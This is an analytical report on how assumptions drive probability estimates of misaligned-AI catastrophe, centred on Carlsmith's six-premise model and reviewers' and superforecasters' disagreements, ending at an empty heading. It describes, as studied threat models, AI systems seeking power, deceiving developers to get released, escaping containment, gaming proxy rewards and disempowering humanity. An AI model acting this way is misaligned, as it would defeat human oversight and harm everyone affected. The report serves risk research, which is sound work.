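# Which assumptions drive quantitative estimates of misaligned-AI catastrophe

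## What is a quantitative model of misaligned-AI catastrophe, and when does an assumption dominate it?

AI misalignment is a mismatch between the aims an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. Misaligned-AI catastrophe is the extreme case, in which systems with unintended aims cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The systems need not be conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that extra resources, continued operation or more freedom to act could help a system finish its task. Depending on its design and the constraints around it, a system might therefore seek these things even though nobody set them as goals.

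A risk estimate also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation that leaves some survivors, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term future but may remain alive and prosperous. An estimate that covers only extinction will be lower than one that covers all of these outcomes, even if the forecasters agree about everything else.

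Over the past decade, a few researchers have tried to quantify the chain of events that could lead to a misaligned-AI catastrophe. Their overall estimates differ widely, and the totals alone do little to explain why. Identifying which assumptions most affect an estimate, and how far it would move if one of them changed, is often more informative.

### Inputs, structure and conditional probability

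A quantitative risk model has inputs and a structure. The inputs are numbers, such as the chance that developers build sufficiently capable AI by a given year. The structure is the rule that combines those numbers into an overall risk estimate.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of working to nuclear and aerospace engineering, and in particular to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts split a reactor disaster into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into an overall estimate. They used fault trees, which start from the disaster and work backwards through the failures that could produce it, and event trees, which start from an initial fault and work forwards, branching wherever a safety system either succeeds or fails. Engineers can often estimate the probabilities from records of how real components behave.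 No such records exist for a misaligned-AI catastrophe, so most of the inputs are expert or personal judgements.

In a fault tree, an AND gate means every listed failure has to occur, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The choice of gate can matter more than the input probabilities. Suppose two safeguards each have an independent 30% chance of failing. The probability of disaster is 9% if it requires both to fail and 51% if either failure is enough.

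Most numerical work on misaligned AI has used the AND form. The modeller lists successive conditions for catastrophe and multiplies their probabilities, a method this report calls premise decomposition. The multiplication is correct only if each probability is conditional, meaning that the forecaster estimates it assuming all the earlier conditions hold. For example, a forecaster might see a 50% chance that developers build a certain kind of system, and a 20% chance that they build one that is misaligned. The probability of misalignment given that developers build the system is then 40%, and multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 gives the correct 20%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 would count the doubt about building twice and give 10%.

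### A three-factor example

This toy model uses invented numbers to show how a ranking of assumptions can depend on the ranking method. In the model, catastrophe requires that someone builds a powerful system, that the system is misaligned, and that nobody stops it in time. Each condition's probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the central estimate for the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18.

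| Condition | Central value | Plausible range | Maximum multiplier | Total across the range | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds it | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 1.1 | 0.160 to 0.200 | 0.040 |
| It is misaligned | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.045 to 0.315 | 0.270 |
| Nobody stops it | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.162 to 0.198 | 0.036 |

The last two columns vary one condition at a time and hold the others at their central values. A Monte Carlo simulation varies them all together. It draws a random value for each condition from its range, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, the average result is again 0.18. But a single run can give a risk anywhere from 0.036 to 0.385, and about 21% of runs fall below 0.10. A central estimate alone doesn't show this spread.

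Independence is a strong assumption. Someone who learns that alignment is harder than expected may reasonably conclude that misaligned systems will also be harder to stop, in which case the draws should be positively correlated.

### Four meanings of "dominant"

An assumption can dominate by having a *large maximum multiplier*, the factor by which the total would grow if one condition became certain and the others stayed fixed. This factor equals one divided by the condition's probability, so misalignment comes first (2.5), followed by the failure to stop the system (2.0) and then building (1.1). The multiplier is easy to compute and shows the most that one input could raise the estimate, but it does not reflect how uncertain anyone is about that input. It also has no useful downward counterpart, because setting any condition's probability to zero makes the total zero.

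If assumptions are ranked by how much the estimate swings across each one's plausible range, misalignment still comes first by a wide margin, but building the system now ranks above failing to stop it. Building has a smaller multiplier but a wider range. The two swings differ by only 0.004, and a slightly wider range for stopping the system, 0.44 to 0.56, would reverse the order again. These rankings therefore depend heavily on the ranges the analyst chooses, which for AI risk are usually also a matter of judgement.

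An assumption can dominate a model by explaining *a large share of the disagreement between people*. Suppose two forecasters both give 0.4 for misalignment and 0.5 for the failure to stop the system, and both say the misalignment figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. One gives 0.8 for building the system and the other gives 1, so their totals are 0.16 and 0.20. The entire gap comes from building, the condition with the smallest multiplier. Misalignment explains none of it, despite its wide range, because both forecasters gave the same estimate. Measuring dominance in this sense requires each forecaster's answer to each question, not just a range around the group's average.

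An assumption can dominate a model because learning its value would best separate low-risk from high-risk worlds. To test this, the analyst sets a threshold, say at 0.10, and asks which input would best show whether the true risk is above or below it. In the toy simulation, learning that the probability of misalignment is 0.1 puts every run below the threshold, and learning that it is 0.7 puts every run above it. Learning the value for building moves the share of runs below the threshold only between 25% and 17%, and learning the value for stopping the system has almost the same effect. The result depends on the threshold. At 0.03, no run falls below it, so no input separates low-risk from high-risk runs.

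An input can rank first on all of these measures even if nobody can do much about it. The measures describe an estimate, so choosing where to intervene also requires some knowledge of what an intervention would cost and how far it would shift the input.

### How many numerical models exist?

Very few quantitative models of misaligned-AI catastrophe exist. In 2022, Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* reviewed the archives of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where much of this debate takes place. It counted only work that set out the logical steps from the present to an AI catastrophe and gave each step a probability. This excluded well-known books and essays that argue for the danger without assigning numbers to it.

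The eleven models Bates found share one structure. It comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of six premises. The other ten models come from reviews of that report, whose writers put their own numbers into substantially the same model. When Bates asked forum users what he had missed, they pointed him to about twenty estimates of individual steps but no other complete model. Agreement among the eleven is therefore limited evidence, because the reviewers tested Carlsmith's inputs and a flaw in the shared structure would affect all of the totals.

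Bates searched forums, and his count omits at least one earlier quantitative journal article. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) presented an initial quantitative analysis and found that differences in expert judgement can greatly affect the estimated risk. It therefore reported dominance in the sense of disagreement several years before the forum literature took up the question.

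More numerical work has appeared since 2022. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes an interactive model that the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) released in 2023. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of threat pathways from a 2026 research camp. Users enter their own probabilities and see how sensitive their total is to each assumption.

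Two personal estimates show that the method of combining claims can affect the result more than the claims themselves. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) used an argument with eleven claims to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)". A follow-up post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, raises the estimate about sixfold. Some of the increase reflects new evidence about the claims, but most of it comes from removing an adjustment that had reduced their combined result by more than a factor of ten, which Robins came to see as a mistake.

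Some numerical models track how a system changes over time instead of multiplying premises. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* models the building of new AI systems as a contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour. Each kind tends to reproduce itself in the next generation of systems, but cooperative labour sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, which the post calls leakage. Monitoring and repair counteract this. On the central settings, uncooperative labour settles at about 25% of the total, above the 10% threshold for high risk, which EleutherAI concedes is somewhat arbitrary. Halving the leakage brings the share just under that threshold.

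The post also ranks its assumptions. More leakage, or highly effective growth strategies among uncooperative systems, would worsen the outcome more than an advantage in evading detection would. This ranking isn't directly comparable to a ranking of Carlsmith's premises, because the output is a share of AI labour, which doesn't directly measure the probability of catastrophe.

### Models that map pathways without numbers

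Most research on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative. Jackson and colleagues observe that its scenarios have grown more sophisticated, but methods for assigning probabilities to them or comparing their importance remain limited. Two examples, ten years apart, show what qualitative research can contribute to judging whether an assumption dominates a model.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, that arises when an initial "seed" system repeatedly improves itself. Six conditions must all hold for catastrophe:

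- Self-improvement of this kind can produce superintelligence.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, and the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Below this top level, the tree has many OR gates. The goals can end up unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, because the theory is wrong, because engineers implement it badly, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. A single probability for the fourth condition would combine all these separate failures, and a more detailed model might show that one of them accounts for most of it.

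Barrett and Baum left the conditions as true-or-false variables. They explained that many of the quantities were highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research than one paper allowed. They also marked two gates "AND/OR?" in the part of the tree that covers specific safety measures, because they could not tell which logic applied. They suggested that a later modeller could assign a probability to each version. For the two 30% safeguards above, equal weight on AND and OR would give a risk of 30%, which differs from the result of either version alone.

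Their tree also shows why changing one input at a time can mislead: the date a seed AI arrives affects at least two other conditions, in opposite directions. An early seed AI might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but it would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe. Their endpoint also differs from the one used here. For the purposes of the paper, Barrett and Baum assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so a permanent but benign loss of control would not count.

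Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis of October 2026 counts permanent disempowerment and divides the total risk into two parts. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, multiplied by the chance that humanity fails to avoid permanent loss given that catastrophe. The second covers permanent losses without such a catastrophe, for instance through a slow transfer of authority to AI systems. A model that includes only sudden disasters assumes the second part is zero, and that assumption could drive the result.

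They also warn against reading the chance of recovery in isolation. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 0.20 and that humanity would recover in half of cases, so the probability of permanent loss is 0.10. A new safeguard then cuts the probability of a recoverable catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.02 and that of an unrecoverable one from 0.10 to 0.08. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe falls from 50% to 20%, even though permanent loss has become less likely.

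The analysis does not estimate any of these quantities, and it states that it provides "neither calibrated sensitivities nor a ranking of the assumptions dominating total risk". The reason it gives is that the importance of an assumption varies between autonomous misalignment, deliberate misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment, so anyone comparing two assessments should look at the pathways behind them before comparing the final probabilities.

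## How much does each premise move Carlsmith's six-premise estimate?

All eleven models in Bates's review are based on the argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070 and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then. In April 2021 he put the probability at about 5%. He called this estimate unstable and subjective, and hoped that giving a number for each premise would help people who disagreed with him say where.

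Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, making and carrying out plans to reach objectives based on a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their model covers what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, doesn't qualify because it plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board.

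This bar is lower than human-level ability at everything, and he accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. A stricter definition would lower the first probability and probably raise some of the later ones.

### The six premises

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises hold.

Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that building APS systems will be possible and financially feasible by 2070. He spends little time on this premise and relies on forecasts available in 2021. Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates from trends in machine learning, gave a probability above 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence was 2038. In a 2017 survey, experts gave a median chance of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending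 on the question, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066. The same experts gave only a 3% or 10% chance of full automation of labour by that year, so Carlsmith puts little weight on the exact figures. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thought anything under about 10% would be "weirdly confident".

If such systems are feasible, he estimates an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them. He uses "incentives" broadly enough that if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. So the premise could hold because planning and strategic awareness are useful, because the most efficient training methods produce them, or because they emerge in sophisticated systems even if nobody wants them. He puts most weight on usefulness. The remaining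 20% mainly reflects the chance that collections of specialised systems could do the same work without the dangerous combination of properties. He is wary of his own intuition here because predictions that AI will need the abilities humans use for a task have often been wrong.

The alignment-difficulty premise is that it will be much harder to build an APS system that won't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it meets after release than to build one that will but still looks attractive to release. Carlsmith gives this premise a 40% probability.

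Two problems raise that number. Developers often train systems on a proxy for what they want, and systems exploit the difference between the two. One AI, rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Training also selects systems that perform well but doesn't directly control their goals, so a system may learn a goal that only happened to match good performance during training.

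On the other side, developers don't need a system that would behave well in every physically possible situation, which Carlsmith expects would be very difficult to build. They can limit its capabilities, monitor it and restrict the situations it encounters, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A misaligned system must also look good enough to release. It could do so by deceiving developers, but only if its objectives are long-term enough to make release worth seeking and developers don't notice the deception.

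The fourth premise is that released systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives this 65%. Given strong incentives and a hard alignment problem, he expects the less responsible developers to take the risk and pressure others to follow. The remaining 35% comes partly from "warning shots", in which weaker systems misbehave in ways people can still correct. Limits on the systems' abilities or time horizons might also reduce the damage, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

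He then gives a 40% probability to this power-seeking growing until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and 60% to people correcting it before then. A trillion dollars of damage is a long way from a permanent loss of control, and serious incidents could lead to product recalls, regulation or international agreements. Societies have held back from human cloning and cut their use of nuclear power after accidents. Climate change makes him less hopeful, because scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. The premise doesn't require a single AI to take over the world, because many competing systems could together leave humans without power.

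Carlsmith gives 95% to the last premise, that permanent and unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He admits that he hasn't thought about this premise very much. Someone who expects advanced AI systems to converge on good values, or to have valuable lives of their own, could reasonably give a lower number. If a permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe in itself, the premise can be dropped, which raises the total from 5.1% to 5.4%.

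The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as a dangerous system escaping from a laboratory that never meant to release it, or someone building one out of scientific curiosity. The 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk he had in mind, even for the period before 2070.

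### Maximum multipliers

Because the estimate is the product of six probabilities, changing any one of them by some factor changes the total by the same factor. Cutting the probability of alignment difficulty by a tenth, from 40% to 36%, lowers the total from 5.14% to 4.62%, and so does cutting the last premise by a tenth, from 95% to 85.5%. Any ranking of the premises therefore has to come from how far each probability can move.

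Upwards, the limit is certainty, and the maximum multiplier shows how far away it is.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Maximum multiplier | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| 2. Deployment incentives | 80% | 52% | 1.25 | 6.4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 2.50 | 12.8% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
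| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 2.50 | 12.8% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 1.05 | 5.4% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment affect the estimate most, and by equal amounts. Certainty about both would raise the total to 32%, compared with 16% for certainty about the other four premises. On timelines, certainty that APS systems will arrive before 2070 would add less than three percentage points.

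The exact tie means little, because Carlsmith states every probability as a multiple of five percentage points, and a five-point change in either premise would break it. He also finds alignment difficulty unusually hard to estimate, because it depends on how a system's abilities, objectives and circumstances interact. The multiplier doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

Any of the six premises can take the total to zero, so the multipliers don't show how far each one could lower the estimate. The last premise can barely raise the estimate, but a reader who gave it 10%, because they expected AI systems to create a good future without human control, would cut the total to about 0.5%. Giving the timelines premise 10% would cut the total to 0.8%, and Carlsmith thought forecasters who went below 10% were being weirdly confident. How far a premise can lower the estimate depends on the lowest probability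 a reasonable person could give it, which Carlsmith's central numbers don't show.

A fairer comparison gives each premise the same amount of new evidence. Suppose someone finds evidence that is twice as likely if a premise is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, this doubles the odds on the premise, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence of the same strength in the other direction halves the odds. If only one premise changes at a time, the total moves as follows:

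| Premise changed | Total if its odds halve | Total if its odds double |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty or disempowerment | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Timelines or high-impact power-seeking | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Deployment incentives | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Existential catastrophe | 4.9% | 5.3% |

The premises rank in the same order as they do by maximum multiplier, and the order holds whether evidence raises or lowers a premise's probability. For small changes, the effect of a given piece of evidence on the total is proportional to one minus the premise's probability, which is 0.60 for the two leading premises and 0.05 for the last. Evidence therefore moves the total most when it concerns a premise the forecaster thinks is probably false. This comparison assumes that equally strong evidence is available on every premise, but it may be much easier to learn about timelines than about whether humanity could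 recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

### Low-end and high-end inputs

Carlsmith tested his estimate by assigning low-end and then high-end probabilities to the premises. The overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He doesn't list the values he used, so the test doesn't show how much each premise contributes to that range.

Some of the missing detail follows from arithmetic. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so if alignment difficulty had stayed at 40%, the total could have reached 40% only if the other five premises were certain. The same is true of disempowerment. Carlsmith's high-end inputs therefore almost certainly raised both well above 40%.

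His high-end values are also about twice as far from his best guesses as his low-end values are, counted in doublings or halvings of the odds. Halving the odds on all six premises gives a total of 0.9%, close to his low end. Doubling them gives 17.6%, and reaching his high end of 40% takes a little more than a quadrupling. He suggests that variation towards higher risk may be more worrying.

Carlsmith also drew each premise's value at random from a distribution. This narrowed the range a little, as expected, because six independent draws are rarely all extreme in the same direction. He warns that this method misses some correlations. If the same mistake about AI has made several of his numbers too low, the high-end case is more likely than independent sampling suggests.

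Carlsmith's central estimate drifted between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he was considering. Raising any single premise to certainty would multiply the estimate by at most 2.5, too little to explain a tenfold swing. Small changes in several premises, none of which would look like a change of mind by itself, could produce one more easily. If each of the first five premises rose by about 14% of its value, or between 6 and 11 percentage points, the total would almost double to 10%.

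### Shorter versions of the argument

A long list of premises can push an estimate down if the forecaster is reluctant to give any one of them a very high probability. Critics have made much of this problem, and Carlsmith raises it himself. As a partial check, his appendix restates the argument with three premises:

- It will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems by 2070 (65%).
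- Building ones that stay aligned in practice will be much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive to release (35%).
- Misaligned systems, once released, will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The second figure is lower than the 40% in the long version because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems. Without those incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive. The three numbers multiply to 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

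The short version should give a total at least as high as the long one, because any future in which all six premises hold is also one in which these three hold, and the short version also includes some futures without strong incentives. Yet its total is about half a percentage point lower, at 4.6% against 5.1%. The gap doesn't matter for the conclusion, and Carlsmith regards small differences as noise, but it gives a rough idea of how precisely even a careful author can make these judgements while trying to keep his numbers consistent. Another weakness, which he points out himself, is that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises by the time he wrote the three.

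Shortening the argument also changes the ranking. The maximum multipliers are now 1.54 for timelines, 2.86 for alignment difficulty and 5.0 for the final premise, which combines power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe. Alignment difficulty no longer shares first place, although Carlsmith has hardly changed his view of the risk. Splitting a premise has the opposite effect. Two sub-premises of about 63% each would multiply to the same 40% for alignment difficulty, but each would have a maximum multiplier of only 1.58, barely above that of timelines. Because a premise's maximum multiplier depends on how the premise is worded, multipliers from two models are comparable only if their premises cover the same claims.

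The appendix also reverses the argument to estimate the probability that things go well. In the full-length positive version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, there is a 20% chance that strong incentives to build them won't exist, and so on down to a 5% chance that disempowerment won't be a catastrophe. This gives a probability of about 95% that the world avoids this kind of catastrophe.

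This version shows how much each premise contributes to the roughly 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. About 35 percentage points come from APS systems not being feasible in time and 31 from alignment not being much harder. Weak incentives contribute 13, successful correction 8, the absence of high-impact power-seeking 7, and the last premise less than one. Timelines are therefore the largest single reason Carlsmith thought the world would probably be fine until 2070, although changing some other premises could increase his estimate much more. Much of their lead is an effect of order, because the first premise is counted as ruling out futures that a later one might have ruled out anyway.

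### The rise to above 10%

In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He left the original six probabilities and the 5% calculation unchanged. The note doesn't give new premise probabilities or explain the increase, so readers can't tell which probabilities he revised.

Carlsmith's original numbers limit which changes could have raised his estimate above 10%. Certainty about timelines alone would bring the product to 7.9%, and certainty about both timelines and incentives would bring it to 9.9%. To pass 10% within the six-premise structure, at least one of the later premises has to rise. Raising alignment difficulty alone from 40% to about 78% would be enough, as would the same increase in disempowerment. The extra point or two he allowed for catastrophes outside the premises could close a small gap, so an explanation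 based mainly on timelines isn't impossible, but it would require him to have become nearly certain that APS systems would be feasible before 2070.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) says he came to give less weight to his gut scepticism about AI risk. For years he had found the arguments serious while still expecting, at a gut level, that life would carry on as normal, and he had treated that mismatch as a possible sign that the arguments were wrong. The change in weighting could raise his estimates for several premises together, since a vague feeling that such things don't happen might have held down his figures for alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment. This link is a guess, because he doesn't connect the change to the six numbers when he introduces it.

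Carlsmith also explains in the essay that someone with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for a claim will later double. So before his revision, when his estimate was 5%, he should have given at most even odds to ever reaching 10%. He points out that under this rule, a person who sees a small risk, conditional on something likely but not certain, can still expect their estimate to rise before it falls.

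Carlsmith's April 2021 numbers gave APS systems a 65% chance of proving feasible by 2070. If they did, the estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%, and if they didn't, it would fall to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, those outcomes still average 5.1%. If strong incentives to build the systems then appeared too, the estimate would rise to 9.9%. It would rise much further, to 24.7%, if aligned systems also proved much harder to build than misaligned ones that were still attractive to deploy, even before any AI system had done a trillion dollars of damage.

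## Which premises do experts and superforecasters disagree about most?

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the answers of the twelve who allowed publication. An academic economist who studies AI also wrote a review but kept it private. The instructions asked only for rough probabilities and defined them through bets. For example, someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a particular face than if the event happens.

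The table lists the twelve reviewers and Carlsmith from the highest overall estimate to the lowest. The last two rows give median answers from a separate group of professional forecasters.

| Respondent | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact power-seeking | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall, as stated | Use of the six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
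| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | – | – | >77% | Rejected; used three steps |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | Answered, with doubts |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | Answered, with doubts |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Answered |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | Answered |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | *Author* |
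| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | Answered |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | No figure for premise 6 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Answered; wanted a simpler structure |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | Answered |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Answered |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% | No figure for premise 3 |
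| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | Answered |
| *Superforecasters, September 2022* | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% | *Answered alone* |
| *Superforecasters, May 2023* | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% | *Answered after discussion* |

The highest overall estimate is more than three million times the lowest. Soares rejected the six steps because he thought humanity's survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on many conditions all being met. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland worries that asking how to avoid catastrophe may bias everyone's estimates downwards. Kokotajlo's estimates for the six steps multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate.

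### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have "superforecasters" review the report. Superforecasters have a strong record of accurate predictions, though mostly on questions that resolve much sooner than 2070. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023), twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, first answered alone. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added judgements. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

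The superforecasters thought the first three premises, which concern whether people will build dangerous systems, more likely than Carlsmith did. They thought the last three, which concern what would happen next, much less likely. Using their figures for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty would double his estimate. Using their figures for the other three as well would then divide the result by about fifty, with disempowerment alone contributing a factor of eight.

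The superforecasters' direct estimate that all six premises hold was 1% in May, while their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%. The product of the medians doesn't have to match the direct estimate, but the two also moved in opposite directions after September, when the product was 0.9% and the direct estimate was 0.3%. Good Judgment's survey had asked whether the long list of premises was making people's products too low, a problem sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy.

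The group's answers to the supplementary questions are also hard to reconcile with its estimates for the premises. It put the chance of artificial general intelligence existing by 2070 at 40%, half its figure for APS systems being feasible by then. Carlsmith accepts that the two thresholds differ, but he isn't sure they differ by that much. Assuming artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, the group saw a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 through losing control of such a system.

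Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards the group. The written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, he was unsure how far to trust raw numbers on questions this distant, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. He concedes that good forecasters' biggest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to see in a written review.

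### Sharing out the disagreement

Comparing medians shows where two parties differ. To see where a whole group differs, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the product of the six probabilities into a sum:

log(total) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄ + log p₅ + log p₆

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair:

Var(log total) = Σ Var(log pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(log pᵢ, log pⱼ), counting each pair once

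A premise has a high variance if people gave very different figures for it. Two premises have a positive covariance if people who gave low figures for one also tended to give low figures for the other. In the table below, each premise's share is its own variance plus half of every covariance term it appears in, so each column adds up to 100%. A share can be slightly negative if people with low totals tended to give that premise a high probability.

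The shares are this report's own calculation, based on the product of each person's six figures rather than their stated overall estimate. Nine reviewers answered all six questions. Nineteen superforecasters gave usable first-round answers. Of the other two, one put disempowerment at 0%, which has no logarithm, and one gave no figure for alignment difficulty.

| Premise | Nine reviewers | Without Thorstad (lowest) | Without Thorstad and Kokotajlo (highest) | Nineteen superforecasters |
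|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 1% | 20% | 23% | 0% |
| 2. Incentives | 9% | 2% | −2% | −2% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% | 28% | 3% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 6% | 17% | 14% | 45% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 36% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0% | 11% | 12% | 21% |

Thorstad's answers produce most of the first column. He gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment, and removing his answers eliminates 84% of the variance in the reviewers' totals. With them included, the variances of the six premises make up only 43% of the total variance, and the covariances make up the rest. The covariance between alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone accounts for 36%.

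Without Thorstad, no single premise stands out. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for 25% of the disagreement, and timelines and high-impact power-seeking follow fairly closely. Removing Kokotajlo as well changes the shares by only a few percentage points. If covariances are ignored, high-impact power-seeking would come first with Thorstad removed, but that lead also depends on one person, the first anonymous reviewer, who put its probability at 10%.

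That reviewer then gave disempowerment 90%. Aschenbrenner did nearly the reverse, with 65% for premise 4 and 20% for premise 5. Their reasons overlap, since both expected people to react to early failures in time, but the reviewer counted this under premise 4 and Aschenbrenner under premise 5. Multiplying each one's two estimates gives similar results, 9% and 13%. Their disagreement over "serious damage" and "permanent damage" therefore comes partly from counting the same expectation under different premises.

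Shares calculated this way can be added, so the two premises can be combined into one question, whether released systems will go on to disempower humanity if developers face a hard alignment problem. That question accounts for 42% of the spread among all nine reviewers, 42% without Thorstad, and 39% without Thorstad and Kokotajlo. Alignment difficulty accounts for a larger share only in the full sample, at 48%.

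The calculation leaves out Wallace because he gave no figure for the last premise. Dropping that premise, adding Wallace and leaving out Thorstad makes timelines the largest single source of disagreement, at 31%, because Wallace gave the timelines premise a probability of 10%. Premises 4 and 5 together still account for more, at 38%.

Among the superforecasters the pattern is much stronger. The last three premises account for almost all of their spread, and premises 4 and 5 for 78%. When the people with the highest and lowest totals are removed, disempowerment becomes the largest of the last three at 43%, but the three together still account for 98% of the spread, and premises 4 and 5 for 62%. The superforecasters disagree with each other about the same premises that separate them from Carlsmith.

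On a log scale, the gap between 0.1% and 1% counts as much as the gap between 10% and 100%, so very small estimates get a lot of weight. In percentage points, the nine reviewers disagree most about disempowerment, with a standard deviation of 32 points, compared with 29 for alignment difficulty and 28 for high-impact power-seeking. Open Philanthropy didn't choose the reviewers at random, and any curve fitted to their answers, like the one the MTAIR project later produced, is based on only about a dozen people.

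### Would people stop misaligned systems in time?

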